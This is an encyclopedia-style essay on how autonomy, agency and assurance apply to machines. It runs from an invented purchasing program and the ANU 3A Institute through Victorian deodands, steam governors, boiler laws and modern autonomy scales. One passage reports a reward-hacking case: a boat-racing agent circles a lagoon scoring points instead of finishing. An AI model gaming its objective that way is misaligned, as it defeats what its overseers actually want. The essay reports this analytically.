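# Autonomy, agency and assurance as concepts for intelligent machines

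## Three questions about machines that act

Autonomy, agency and assurance are concepts for describing machines that do things without a person working every control. Autonomy is the extent to which a machine operates without a person's involvement. Agency is the capacity to act rather than merely have effects, and people disagree about what that capacity requires. Assurance is justified confidence that a stated claim about a system is true, and also the work of producing that confidence. All three concepts apply to old and simple machines as well as to artificial intelligence. They are important for AI agents, which are software systems that use an AI model and tools, such as a web browser or a company's ordering system, to pursue a goal over several steps.

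An invented example helps distinguish them. A manufacturer uses a purchasing program to restock its storeroom. The program may spend up to $5,000 per order without approval, and a manager must approve anything larger. The storeroom needs 100 valves, which would cost $40 at $0.40 each, but the program orders 10,000. The order costs $4,000, which is under the limit, so nobody has to review it before it goes out.

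The first question is how far the program was working without a person. It placed this order entirely on its own, and at that price it could have bought 12,500 valves before anyone had to sign. The second is who did the buying. One could say the program did, the manufacturer did by means of the program, or whoever set the limit did, and the answer affects who pays for the 9,900 valves that nobody needs. The third is what grounds the manufacturer had for trusting the program with its money. It might have had excellent grounds or none, and the answers to the other two questions would be the same.

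### Words with more than one meaning

Automation differs from autonomy, although people often use "automated" and "autonomous" as synonyms. Automation is a machine carrying out a task that a person would otherwise do. The purchasing program automates the work of a buying clerk. If the manufacturer cut its spending limit to zero, so that a manager had to approve every order, the program would be less autonomous but would still automate that work. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) similarly argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can treat an agent's level of autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from what the agent is capable of. Engineers have drawn up various scales for degrees of autonomy, and most of the degrees depend on what is left for the operator to do. The operator is the person who directs or supervises a machine while it runs, such as a manager watching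 the orders go out, rather than a programmer who wrote the code and has since left.

Philosophers use "autonomy" in a more demanding sense, to mean governing oneself by one's own reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry describes two influential accounts of this. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents in having desires about their own desires. A smoker, for example, may crave a cigarette and also want not to act on the craving. Michael Bratman instead appeals to what he calls self-governing policies, a person's standing commitments about which desires to count as reasons when deciding what to do. A program can reorder stock all night without having such desires or policies. By contrast, a junior buyer whose every order needs a countersignature governs herself in the philosopher's sense but has almost no autonomy in the engineer's.

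"Agent" is even more ambiguous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, the earliest English use in the Oxford English Dictionary is from a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where an agent is a force capable of acting on matter. Acid and rust are agents in that sense. Philosophers usually reserve the word for something that can perform intentional actions. What the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard conception also counts unintended doings as actions, but only because they derive from intended ones. Someone who alerts a burglar by turning on a light has done both things, though she meant only to turn on the light.

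On the standard conception, if the program intended to order valves, then ordering 9,900 too many was an unintentional action. If it intended nothing, it had effects but performed no action, and any action was that of the people who set it running. Some philosophers find this standard too demanding and hold that simple organisms act without having beliefs, desires or intentions.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from an influential summary of American law, defines legal agency as the fiduciary relationship (one that carries a duty of loyalty) in which one person, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. Both have to assent. Somebody buying his own lunch acts without representing anyone. The purchasing program does a representative's job, sending out orders in the manufacturer's name, but the trade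 name "AI agent" doesn't settle whether it acts in the philosopher's sense or is an agent in the legal one. On its face it fails the legal definition, which requires two persons who each assent, because software is not obviously a person or obviously able to assent to anything.

Calling a machine an "agent" tends to suggest that it is also a moral agent or a legal person. A moral agent is a being that others can rightly hold responsible for what it does. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name, such as a company. A two-year-old who pulls a vase off a table has acted, and is a legal person who can inherit a house, but is not a moral agent. So the fact that a machine acted does not by itself show that it is to blame, and neither acting nor being to blame is enough to show that it should have legal standing.

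Assurance requires evidence that a machine is safe, and it can be confused with safety itself. The purchasing program might have run for a year without a bad order because its code was sound, or because the awkward case had not come up yet. Without tests or some analysis of the code, the manufacturer could not tell which. A machine can be safe but have no assurance because nobody has evidence of its safety. A claim backed by good evidence can also turn out to be false, since justified confidence falls short of certainty.

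It also matters which claim the evidence supports. "No single order over $5,000 goes out without approval" was true before the valve order and stayed true after it. The manufacturer could have tested that limit repeatedly and been right to rely on it. But the limit does not cap quantity or total spending, so the program could place ten $4,000 orders without approval. Testing the limit would not have supported the claim that the program orders what the storeroom needs, which was false. Engineers who have to justify confidence in dangerous equipment often set out their reasoning from evidence to claim in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

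### The Autonomy, Agency and Assurance Institute

In September 2017 the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra announced the Autonomy, Agency and Assurance Institute, known as the 3A Institute or 3Ai. Its co-founder was Data61, the data research arm of Australia's national science agency. Genevieve Bell, an anthropologist who had recently come from the chipmaker Intel, led the institute. In the announcement by ANU (2017), she described assurance as a broad term taking in "risk, indemnity, privacy, trust". That is wider than the definition above, because indemnity, for example, concerns who pays after something has gone wrong rather than whether anyone had good grounds for confidence beforehand.

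The institute wanted to found a new branch of engineering for AI and for cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls physical things. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *Why we need a cybernetic future* (2020) presents the railway engineers who helped steam power spread safely as a model for this branch. The institute became the school in 2021, and the school still teaches the master's degree the institute piloted. The degree won reaccreditation for another five years in 2025, according to the school's *2025, Five Years in the Wild* (2025).

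What the institute mainly produced for present purposes is a list of questions. Bell, Daniell and McLennan (2019) published a version of it for policymakers, arguing that a tidy definition of AI matters less than an understanding of the systems into which people build it. Their questions come under seven heads:

- Context: in what setting does the system operate, and how might one determine its boundaries?
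- Autonomy: will all or part of the system have autonomy, and how much can it decide for itself about what it does, with no operator or other limit in the way?
- Agency: will it act or exert power on behalf of others, will it bear responsibility, and will it be subject to laws, controls and restrictions?
- Assurance: what are the concerns about safety, ethics, risk, security and policing, and how will those in charge reassure people that they are safe?
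- Indicators: how will people monitor performance, what will success look like, and do the metrics fit the future they want to live in?
- Interfaces: how will people know that they are interacting with the system, what form will the interaction take, and how might it change the system?
- Purpose: what do people actually want to achieve with it?

Bell and colleagues put purpose last and call it the most important. The valve order shows why the additions to the original three are useful. Price per valve is a faulty indicator on its own, because a purchasing department that used it to judge the program might record the order for 10,000 as a success, particularly if the supplier gave a bulk discount. The interface matters because a sales clerk at the supplier who knew that the customer was a program might have telephoned to check. If the purpose is a well-stocked storeroom at a reasonable cost,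 the spending limit covers only a small part of it.

Of the three questions, the one about agency needs to be divided, because it combines acting for others, bearing responsibility and being subject to law. A human employee normally does all three, which may be why they look like one question. The purchasing program plainly uses the manufacturer's buying power on the manufacturer's behalf, but it is hard to see how it could bear responsibility, since it has no money to repay and nothing to lose. Being subject to law can also mean two things. The law applies to a car in the sense that the car has to pass inspections, but the duty to have it inspected falls on the owner, whereas a company has legal duties of its own.

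Their assurance question also combines two different tasks, finding out whether a machine is safe and reassuring people that it is. A good salesman can reassure people about a machine that is unsafe.

### Whether autonomy and agency are the same question

The anonymous blog Higher Education Whisperer (2017), reporting on a lecture by Bell, objected that asking how much agency machines should have seems to be the same as asking how much autonomy they should have, which would leave the institute with two questions rather than three. A personal blog is weak evidence of what Bell said, but the institute's wording gives grounds for the complaint. The ANU School of Cybernetics, in its account of the founding themes, asks under "agency" how far a system should be able to make decisions without human intervention. In the 2019 article, almost the same question appears under "autonomy".

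The blogger's own example points the other way, though. At the time the Commonwealth Bank of Australia stood accused of 54,000 cases of money laundering, and it was the bank's automated teller machines that had taken in the cash. The bank is not a human being and the machines only processed deposits, so who, the blogger asked, is responsible? Nobody needs to know more about how independently a cash machine works in order to answer that. Its autonomy is clear enough and the responsibility is still open, so the two questions must be different. (The same blogger also complained that none of the three questions was new, citing companies as legal persons and more than a century of autonomous weapons. That is a fair point, but old questions can still be distinct ones.)

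A thermostat is a clearer example of the difference between autonomy and agency. It can run all winter with nobody near it, so it has almost complete autonomy, in the sense of working unattended, but almost no agency. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) discuss a similar device, the motion-sensitive light switch, which only starts one of a fixed set of responses when something outside triggers it. They treat agency as a profile across seven capacities: representing the surroundings, having goals, attaching expected values to the available options, choosing among them, planning, learning from results, and doing all of this more or less without outside control. Only the last of these is autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room has a somewhat fuller profile than a thermostat.

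Chai and Railton, however, define autonomy as the capacity to exercise the other six independently. A thermostat has so little of the six that it would score low on both autonomy and agency under their definition. The claim that autonomy varies independently of agency therefore depends on measuring autonomy by the absence of people, as engineers commonly do. The claim weakens if autonomy is measured by what the machine does with its freedom.

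A drone that a pilot steers from the ground throughout its flight has almost no autonomy. It is an instrument, because the pilot does the acting, perhaps as the legal agent of a surveying firm, which is then the principal. Even so, a heavy drone can kill somebody. Assurance is a separate question, because two drones of the same design can be alike in autonomy and agency but deserve very different levels of confidence if one has thousands of documented flight hours and the other was built in a garage last week and has no records.

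The concepts do affect each other. If the manufacturer in the valve example had set its limit at zero, a manager would have had the chance to notice the 10,000, and it would have mattered less whether anyone had tested how the program handled quantities. More autonomy generally increases the need for assurance but does not provide it.

A company is the opposite case to the thermostat. We say that General Motors is building cars in China, but, as Saylor Academy's *Relationships between Principal and Agent* remarks, we cannot shake hands with General Motors. The company exists and works through its agents, who include its officers and all its employees. Traditionally, it has had no autonomy in the sense of operating without people. Yet it is a legal person and a principal, and it can own a factory and owe a debt. Chai and Railton allow that an organised group may be capable of agency in its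 own right as well as being made up of agents. Whether it is also a moral agent is a separate dispute. If everybody went home, the company would stop, except for whatever they left running, such as the manufacturer's purchasing program, which would go on ordering valves in its name.

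## The same questions before artificial intelligence

### Fines on things that killed people

For more than five centuries, English law allowed an inquest jury to name an animal or movable thing that had killed someone as a deodand, from the Latin for something to be given to God. Its owner then forfeited it, or a sum equal to its value, to the Crown. In *Searching for pigeons in the belfry*, Kirton-Darling recounts how a London jury in the thirteenth century put a value of sixpence on the stair from which a drunken man had fallen to his death.

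The owner need not have done anything wrong. Lord Campbell, who introduced the bill to abolish the rule, told the House of Lords in 1845 that if another man took his sword without permission and killed somebody with it, the Crown would get the sword. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he also explained that what the owner lost depended on whether the object was moving. If a man fell while climbing the wheel of a parked wagon, the owner lost only the wheel, but if the wagon was moving, he lost the wagon, the horses and the load.

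Kirton-Darling argues that the law did not hold the wagon guilty. Courts on the Continent put animals on trial, but an English jury never charged the object with anything. The jury could include the object in its account of how the person had died, or leave it out. The deodand produced a payment without anyone having to decide who was at fault.

Juries found a new use for the deodand with the arrival of steam. In 1840 a steam carriage belonging to Sir George Cayley hit a bank while avoiding a boy, became unmanageable and ran into a silversmith's shop in Sloane Street. The man guiding it later died of his injuries. The jury called the death accidental, but The Spectator reported that the jury also put a deodand of £10 on the carriage to show its disapproval of such machines on common roads. The jurors were judging a whole class of machine and had no other way to register that judgement. Deodands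 on the railways were far larger. In December 1840, according to The Spectator, a jury found that one dead man had murdered another and still put a deodand of £2,000 on the railway engines and tenders.

The best-known case came a year later, early on 24 December 1841, when a Great Western Railway goods train ran into earth that had slid onto the line in Sonning Cutting, near Reading. The company had put its third-class passengers between the engine and the heavy goods wagons, and the wagons crushed them. Eight people died at the scene and a ninth in hospital. Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the company's engineer, testified that passengers were safest in front of the goods wagons, because other trains sometimes ran into the back of a goods train. He may have been right about collisions from behind, but that was not evidence that passengers would be safe if the engine stopped suddenly.

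The jury again found accidental death, put a deodand of £1,000 on the engine, tender and carriages, and attached "great blame" to the company for where it had placed the passengers. A second jury added £100 for the ninth death. The courts overturned both awards and the company never paid them.

Campbell complained that juries had reversed the rule. In law a deodand did not depend on fault, and it did not apply at all where the negligence amounted to manslaughter. Juries, however, fined owners only if they had been careless. The Court of Queen's Bench therefore kept striking down their awards. Sir George Grey, speaking for the government in August 1846, said it had done so in almost every recent case. In the same debate, Hansard records, the attorney general objected that the fine depended on the object's value, not the extent of the injury. An expensive locomotive that killed one man could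 cost its owner more than a cheap cart that killed three.

The money also went to the Crown or the local lord of the manor. Some of it reached bereaved families as a favour, but they had no right to it and could not sue either. According to Hansard, Campbell said that a man with a broken leg could claim against a negligent railway company, but if the company killed him, his relatives got nothing.

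Parliament abolished the deodand in August 1846, after the Commons rejected a motion for further inquiry by 51 votes to 6. In the same month, Parliament gave families a right to sue. Campbell had insisted that the two changes go together because he thought fear of a deodand might make railway directors more careful, and he wanted something to replace that deterrent. According to Hansard, he hoped awards to families would discipline companies that ran trains with poor equipment or unskilled staff.

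Kirton-Darling gives more of the credit for abolition to lobbying by the railways. That is plausible, since they were paying lawyers to fight the fines, but they had as much reason to fear the lawsuits, and Campbell expected them to resist his bills in the Commons. The new right was hard to use, because judges awarded compensation grudgingly and many poor families never got to court. Still, the claim was now against whoever had been negligent, often a company, which is a kind of artificial person much older than the locomotive, and the engine itself was no longer part of the case.

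### An engine that controls its own speed

The question of autonomy is older than the railway. A mill's steam engine sped up when half the looms stopped, because it had less to push against, and slowed down when they started again. Somebody had to stand by and adjust the steam. In 1788 James Watt began fitting his engines with a governor, a device adapted from windmills that adjusted the steam without an attendant.

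The engine turns an upright spindle. Two heavy balls hang from the top of the spindle on hinged arms, and as it spins they swing outward and rise. The arms move a collar that slides on the spindle, and a lever connects the collar to a valve in the steam pipe. If some looms stop, the engine speeds up, the balls rise, and the lever partly closes the valve. Less steam reaches the cylinder, so the engine slows. If the looms restart, the balls sink and the valve opens again.

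The balls settle at a distance h = g/ω² below the hinge, where ω is the speed of rotation in radians per second and g is the acceleration due to gravity. This ignores the weight of the arms and collar. The distance is about 25 centimetres at 60 turns a minute and about 20.5 at 66, so a 10 percent rise in speed lifts the balls by more than 4 centimetres, easily enough to move a valve.

The governor does not restore the old speed exactly. A heavier load requires a wider valve opening, the valve opens wider only when the balls sit lower, and the balls stay lower only while the engine turns a little more slowly than before.

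A governed engine has autonomy over little except its speed. Somebody still has to shovel the coal and watch the water. The governor responds only to speed, so an engine can turn at a steady rate while its boiler is about to burst. The $5,000 limit on the purchasing program has the same weakness, since it responds only to the price of an order. Some machines that operated unattended were meant to do harm, and by 1907 states were making a treaty about one of them, the sea mine.

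### Bursting boilers

Boilers did burst, most notoriously on American steamboats. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. Many of the explosions happened at or near a dock, for a reason few river engineers understood. The pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped when the boat stopped, but the crew kept the fires going to save time. As the water level fell, the fire heated the exposed metal and weakened it.

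Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826 and other states followed, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective because each applied only to travel inside the state. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The federal government responded by paying for research, in what historians regard as its first grant for science. A team at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia spent five years on experiments and blew up some boilers in a quarry. The team disproved the popular theory that water in a boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen then exploded. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people on the rivers knew of it.

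In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151, and within months Congress passed its first safety law. Federal judges appointed inspectors, who had to examine each boiler twice a year, but the Act gave them no criteria. Owners paid the inspector $5 per inspection, his only income from the work, so he had good reason to be quick and agreeable. The Act otherwise relied on holding people liable after an accident. An explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and officers whose fault caused deaths could be charged with manslaughter. In *United States v. Farnham* (1853), the Circuit Court for the Southern District of New York held that prosecutors did not have to prove a captain negligent, and that he was responsible for his engineer's work as well as his own. But hardly anyone sued steamboat owners, who often had no money to pay damages.

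In Britain, The Spectator was coming to doubt that penalties could prevent railway accidents at all. It pointed out in 1851 that every accident already cost the company wrecked carriages at about £300 each and engines at £1,200 or more, yet companies let accidents recur because they focused more on what they saved on wages. If that is right, preventing accidents requires someone to check the machine before it fails.

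Congress moved in that direction in 1852. According to the encyclopedia article *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the Act. That number looks high for explosions alone. The rates Langlois and colleagues give for the western rivers, where the problem was worst, work out to about 390 deaths for all of 1851 and 1852.

The new Act set up a federal inspection service at public expense and gave inspectors the power to license engineers and pilots. It required a proper supply of water and a safety valve in a locked case, so that the crew could not tamper with it. Above all, it required inspectors to test each boiler every year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. A weak boiler would leak or split during the test without the violence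 of a steam explosion.

Langlois and colleagues estimated the effects of the two laws and found none from the 1838 Act. After the 1852 Act, explosions per million person-miles fell from 0.0079 in 1852 to 0.0022 in 1853. By their main estimate, the rate was about 65 percent lower than would be expected from the existing trend, the age of the fleet and the crowding of the boats. But the rate had already fallen by more than 90 percent between 1825 and 1851, without effective regulation.

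The 65 percent figure warrants caution. Pumps that worked while the boat was docked were spreading in the same years, and in 1849 the Patent Office had printed 10,000 copies of a report that included long extracts from the Franklin Institute's findings. By 1859, deaths per mile had also crept back up to about the level of the safest years of the 1840s. The paper itself suggests that the research may have done more good than the rules. Even so, the contrast between the two Acts is informative. Both required inspection, but pumping a boiler up to well above its working pressure is a much better test of whether it will hold than looking at the outside.

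Official approval did not settle every technical question. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the controversy over a patent safety guard that the Treasury introduced under the Act. The inspection service also did not prevent the worst disaster, in April 1865, when the overloaded steamboat *Sultana* exploded and well over a thousand people died.

Insurers then took up much of the work on land. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, and Britain had similar firms. One of them, the Midland Steam Boiler Inspection and Assurance Company, commissioned the accident abstracts in Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872). "Assurance" in its name means insurance, which pays out after a loss, but a firm that must pay for explosions also has a strong motive to look for bad boilers beforehand. Inspection was worth paying for because,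 according to the trade magazine Design World, the most common cause of explosions was rust.

Engineers meanwhile worked on common standards. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers produced a code for testing boilers in 1884. Meier (1903), in *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service*, reported that a boiler makers' committee was pressing federal inspectors to revise their rules. Hartford still counted 365 explosions in 1897, and Massachusetts wrote detailed rules only after an explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory there in 1905. The engineers' society followed with its boiler construction code of 1914.

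### Whether AI is still at the mine-engine stage

Genevieve Bell, who led the 3A Institute, often compares AI with steam before the railway. In UX Podcast's *Digital anthropology*, she says that the first steam engines sat on top of mines and pumped out water, and that it took more than a century for the engine to become a locomotive. Even then, a railway needed tracks, tickets, safety rules and a shared time. English towns set their clocks by local noon, which was dangerous when several trains used one track, so the railway companies adopted a common railway time, and Parliament made it the national standard around 1880. Bell asks what AI will change in a similarly unexpected way, and says she doesn't know.

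The question is a good one, but the comparison is doubtful as a claim about where AI stands. Bell's sequence goes from the mine to the railway and leaves out steamboats, which were in commercial service almost two decades before the first public steam railway opened in 1825 and which brought about the first American safety law. A mine engine stayed in one place and did one job. A program that spends a company's money unsupervised is more like a steamboat, a useful machine already out among the public, whose operators often cannot explain why it fails. Nancy Leveson, an expert on software safety, drew much the same parallel between software and high-pressure steam in a paper quoted in the blog post *Steam coming out of your subroutines?*.

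The steamboat comparison has limits too. Boilers burst for a handful of physical reasons, and a boiler that holds at 165 pounds per square inch today will very probably hold at 110 tomorrow. Software has no such margin, so a program that correctly orders 100 valves could still get an order for 101 wrong.

### Purpose without a mind

The governor returned to prominence in the 1940s, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener named a new science of control and communication "cybernetics". He took the word from the Greek for "steersman", which is also the source, through Latin, of "governor".

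Wiener had laid the groundwork in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), written with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow. They proposed classifying things by their observable behaviour, regardless of what is inside them. They called behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed towards a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo that homes in on a ship meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its movement is not directed towards any final condition, even though somebody made the clock for a purpose.

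"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" then divided purposeful behaviour according to whether feedback corrects it along the way. A frog striking at a fly does not correct its strike once it has begun. The homing torpedo keeps turning by an amount that depends on how far off course it is, and the paper reserved the old philosophical word "teleological" for behaviour of that kind. Some feedback also involves prediction, as when a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be. The paper also argued that people and machines can fail in the same way. A patient with damage to the cerebellum who reaches for a glass of water overshoots, corrects too far, and swings back and forth, as a badly adjusted feedback machine does.

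Watt's governor is purposeful under this definition, because the gap between the engine's actual and intended speeds drives the correction. So is a program that compares the stock on the shelf with a target and orders the difference. The definition is appealing because anyone can apply it by watching a machine, without first settling whether the machine has a mind.

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that cybernetics misunderstood purpose. In *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953) he distinguished having a purpose from serving one. An animal must keep taking in food and air to stay alive, so what it perceives matters to it. A feedback machine continues to exist even when it is switched off. Jonas argued that because the machine needs nothing, it has no ends of its own and serves only those of the people who use it.

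One can ask why having ends should require metabolism, since a robot that seeks out its own charger behaves rather as if it were hungry. Jonas could answer that a robot with a flat battery is still a robot. That is true, but it isn't obvious why it should decide the matter. The two accounts also serve different needs. The 1943 definition is right for a sailor in the path of a torpedo, who needs to know that it will correct its course, while Jonas's account is more useful to anyone asking afterwards whose purpose it was. Later tests of agency still divide roughly between these two approaches.

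### Originality and control

A related dispute concerns whether a machine can do anything its makers did not build into it. Ada Lovelace gave the classic denial in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

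Alan Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that machines frequently took him by surprise. He admitted that the surprises often came from his own hasty calculations. His more serious point was that people who think a machine cannot surprise us wrongly assume that whoever knows a set of facts also knows everything that follows from them. He also asked who could be sure that their own original work had not just grown from something a teacher planted. And he expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. If so, the second half of Lovelace's remark is false for such machines, because people can get results from them without knowing how to order those results step by step.

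Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that many people wrongly believe they can always step in and change what a machine does, because they assume it produces only what someone put into it. He thought that assumption was also wrong, and his main example was a checkers program.

A simple game-playing program scores each possible move by giving fixed weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility. A learning program also periodically analyzes the record of past games, calculates which weights would have best fitted the wins, and uses those weights when it resumes play. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could clearly beat the person who had written it.

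The rest of his argument is about time. People might eventually understand everything a machine does, but that does not help if the machine finishes first. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall, however good the brakes are. Wiener stressed that an operator may lack information rather than power, like a patient with sound muscles who falls over because he cannot feel where his legs are. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The 10,000 valves are a smaller example of the same problem. Wiener concluded that where people cannot intervene in time, they had better be sure that the machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". For example, a machine trained on war games with badly chosen rules might win on points but fail to save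 the country.

Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program at IBM, replied in the same journal that September. He accepted that the program could beat him, as he had reported the year before, but he objected to the moral Wiener drew. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's or derived from them by the programmer's rules. It might even rewrite those rules or design a better machine, but only after somebody had told it how. He said that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

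Later machines support Wiener's point about speed, even though they did not learn. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American brokerage Knight Capital sent out more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers, and the firm lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. Staff were able to intervene but lacked the information to do so correctly. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the servers where it was working properly, which made things worse.

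His warning about winning on points has also held up. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by maximising its score. It found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over the same targets as they reappeared, and it outscored human players without finishing the race. As for originality, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol in 2016 that expert commentators at first took for a mistake, and it went on to win the game.

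Samuel could accept all of this. The boat had no will of its own, and somebody at OpenAI had chosen the score it pursued. But almost nothing a machine could do would count against his view, because any result is a consequence of its program and data. His closing dilemma also omits a position many philosophers hold, that human will is real and is itself the product of physical causes. And "the programmer's intentions" hardly describes a boat going round in circles, which no programmer wanted. Samuel was addressing whose intentions a machine carries out, while Wiener worried about whether anyone would find out in time that those intentions were wrong.

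## How machine autonomy is defined and measured

Autonomy can mean governing oneself or operating without an attendant. Samuel's reply to Wiener, that a machine has no will, counts against calling machines autonomous only in the first sense. An engineer who calls a pump autonomous is using the second sense and means that nobody has to stand next to it. Testing for one property gives little evidence of the other.

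### Self-government

Immanuel Kant gave the philosophical sense of autonomy its strictest form in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He held that a will is autonomous when it acts on a law that it gives itself through reason. It is not autonomous if anything else supplies the law, including the person's own appetites. Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges a child the same fair price as everyone else because honesty is good for business. Nobody orders him to do this, but he is not autonomous in Kant's sense because he acts for profit rather than on principle. A purchasing program that follows a reorder rule typed in by its manufacturer is much further from autonomy in this sense.

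Later philosophers required less for autonomy. On Frankfurt's account, it depends on whether people endorse the desires that move them, wherever those desires came from. Gerald Dworkin's *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) treats autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and accept them or try to change them in the light of higher-order preferences and values. In one of his examples, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The ropes take away his liberty, but Dworkin thinks they serve his autonomy because they hold him to what he wants on reflection. By contrast, an engineer who measured autonomy as the degree of operation without outside control would rate the bound Odysseus at zero.

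To meet Dworkin's standard, a machine would need desires or something like them, attitudes towards those desires, and some ability to revise the desires based on those attitudes. Dworkin also wanted this reflection to be free of manipulation. A company that trains a program to approve of its own goals looks rather like a manipulator, but parents also shape what their children approve of. Dworkin therefore already needs a way to tell education from manipulation, and the same distinction could be applied to methods of training machines.

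Wheeler's chapter "Autonomy", in the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, tries to explain self-government as a matter of degree. He takes governing to mean controlling, as in Watt's governor, and borrows three aspects of a machine's control over itself from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. The first is how far past experience, rather than its original programming, has shaped its responses. The second is how far its behaviour organises itself instead of following an external plan, as when simulated birds form a flock by obeying three rules about their nearest neighbours. The third is how far it can inspect and change its own workings. A program that reorders valves whenever stock falls below 100 scores zero on all three. If it learned to forecast demand from past orders, it would score above zero on the first.

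According to Wheeler, scoring high on all three is still not enough for full autonomy. A fully autonomous agent must also be able to form its own plan of life and revise it in light of experience. This raises the questions of what makes a plan the agent's own and whether having one requires consciousness. He suggests first asking an easier question, whether a machine could adopt new beliefs, desires and values in response to evidence. Some neuroscientists think the brain does this by Bayesian inference, which updates probabilities as evidence comes in, and machines already use this method.

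This works better for beliefs than for values. Suppose a buyer learns from reports that a supplier uses forced labour, and no longer wants to deal with that supplier. Bayes' rule can give the probability of forced labour given the reports. It is much less clear what evidence would make it probable that the buyer should care about forced labour, unless the buyer already cared about something similar.

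Wheeler distinguishes all this from a milder sense in which a system is autonomous if people have given it significant control over some activity, such as driving. Engineers use the word in a similar sense, and they have been trying to quantify this kind of autonomy since the 1970s.

### Four ways to number it

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, were studying undersea robots, which are hard to steer moment by moment when signals have to travel through the water as sound. Their 1978 report set out ten ways of dividing a job between a person and a computer:

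1. The person does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. It also suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. It selects an action, which the person may or may not take.
5. It selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. It selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it.
7. It does the whole job and then always tells the person what it did.
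8. It does the whole job and tells the person only if asked.
9. It does the whole job and tells the person only if it decides the person should know.
10. It decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone.

The biggest change is between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, a person must take or approve every action. At level 6, the machine acts unless a person stops it, and from level 7 the person can learn of an action only after it has happened.

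In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens published a revision that split the job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. Each function has its own level of automation, so a radar system might gather and sort data without help but leave every decision to a controller. They were more cautious about automating decisions in risky settings than about automating the collection and analysis of information.

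SAE International, an engineering standards body, published its driving levels in 2014 and has revised them several times. At level 0 the driver does all the sustained driving. At level 1 the car handles either steering or speed, and at level 2 both, but the driver must supervise throughout. At level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person must be ready to take over when the car signals. At level 4 the car can bring itself to a safe stop without help, but it still drives itself only under certain conditions, such as within a mapped district. Level 5 removes the conditions. The 2021 edition advises against the word "autonomous", partly because even the most advanced of these systems follow their users' commands and so do not govern themselves.

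*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels of autonomy by what is left for the user to do. Feng and colleagues illustrate them with an agent that is asked to help a user understand how generative AI has affected the American economy, and that has the same model and tools at every level. At level 1, the user is an operator, who does the research while the agent suggests search terms. At level 2, the user is a collaborator, who splits the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. At level 3, the user is a consultant, who comments on the plan and drafts but may have no way to take the work back. At level 4, the user is an approver, who hears from the agent only when it needs a password, gets stuck or needs approval for something consequential. At level 5, the user is an observer, who can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

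The table shows where the purchasing program falls on each scale for its order of 10,000 valves and for a hypothetical order of 13,000, which would have exceeded the $5,000 limit and needed a manager's approval.

| Scale | What sets the level | 10,000 valves ($4,000) | 13,000 valves ($5,200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Who decides, and when the person finds out | 7, 8 or 9, depending on how it reports | 5 |
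| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | The same, for each of four functions | High on all four | Decision drops to 5, the rest stay high |
| SAE, by analogy | Who copes when the machine cannot go on | 4 | 4, if the order can safely wait |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | 4 | 4 |

On the 1978 scale, the program drops at least two levels when the price passes $5,000. It stays at level 4 on the 2025 scale because an approver signs off on only the big decisions. It would still be at level 4 if the manufacturer cut the limit to $50 and the manager had to approve nearly every order. Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI agent, so approval by a second program would count as user involvement even if no human saw the orders.

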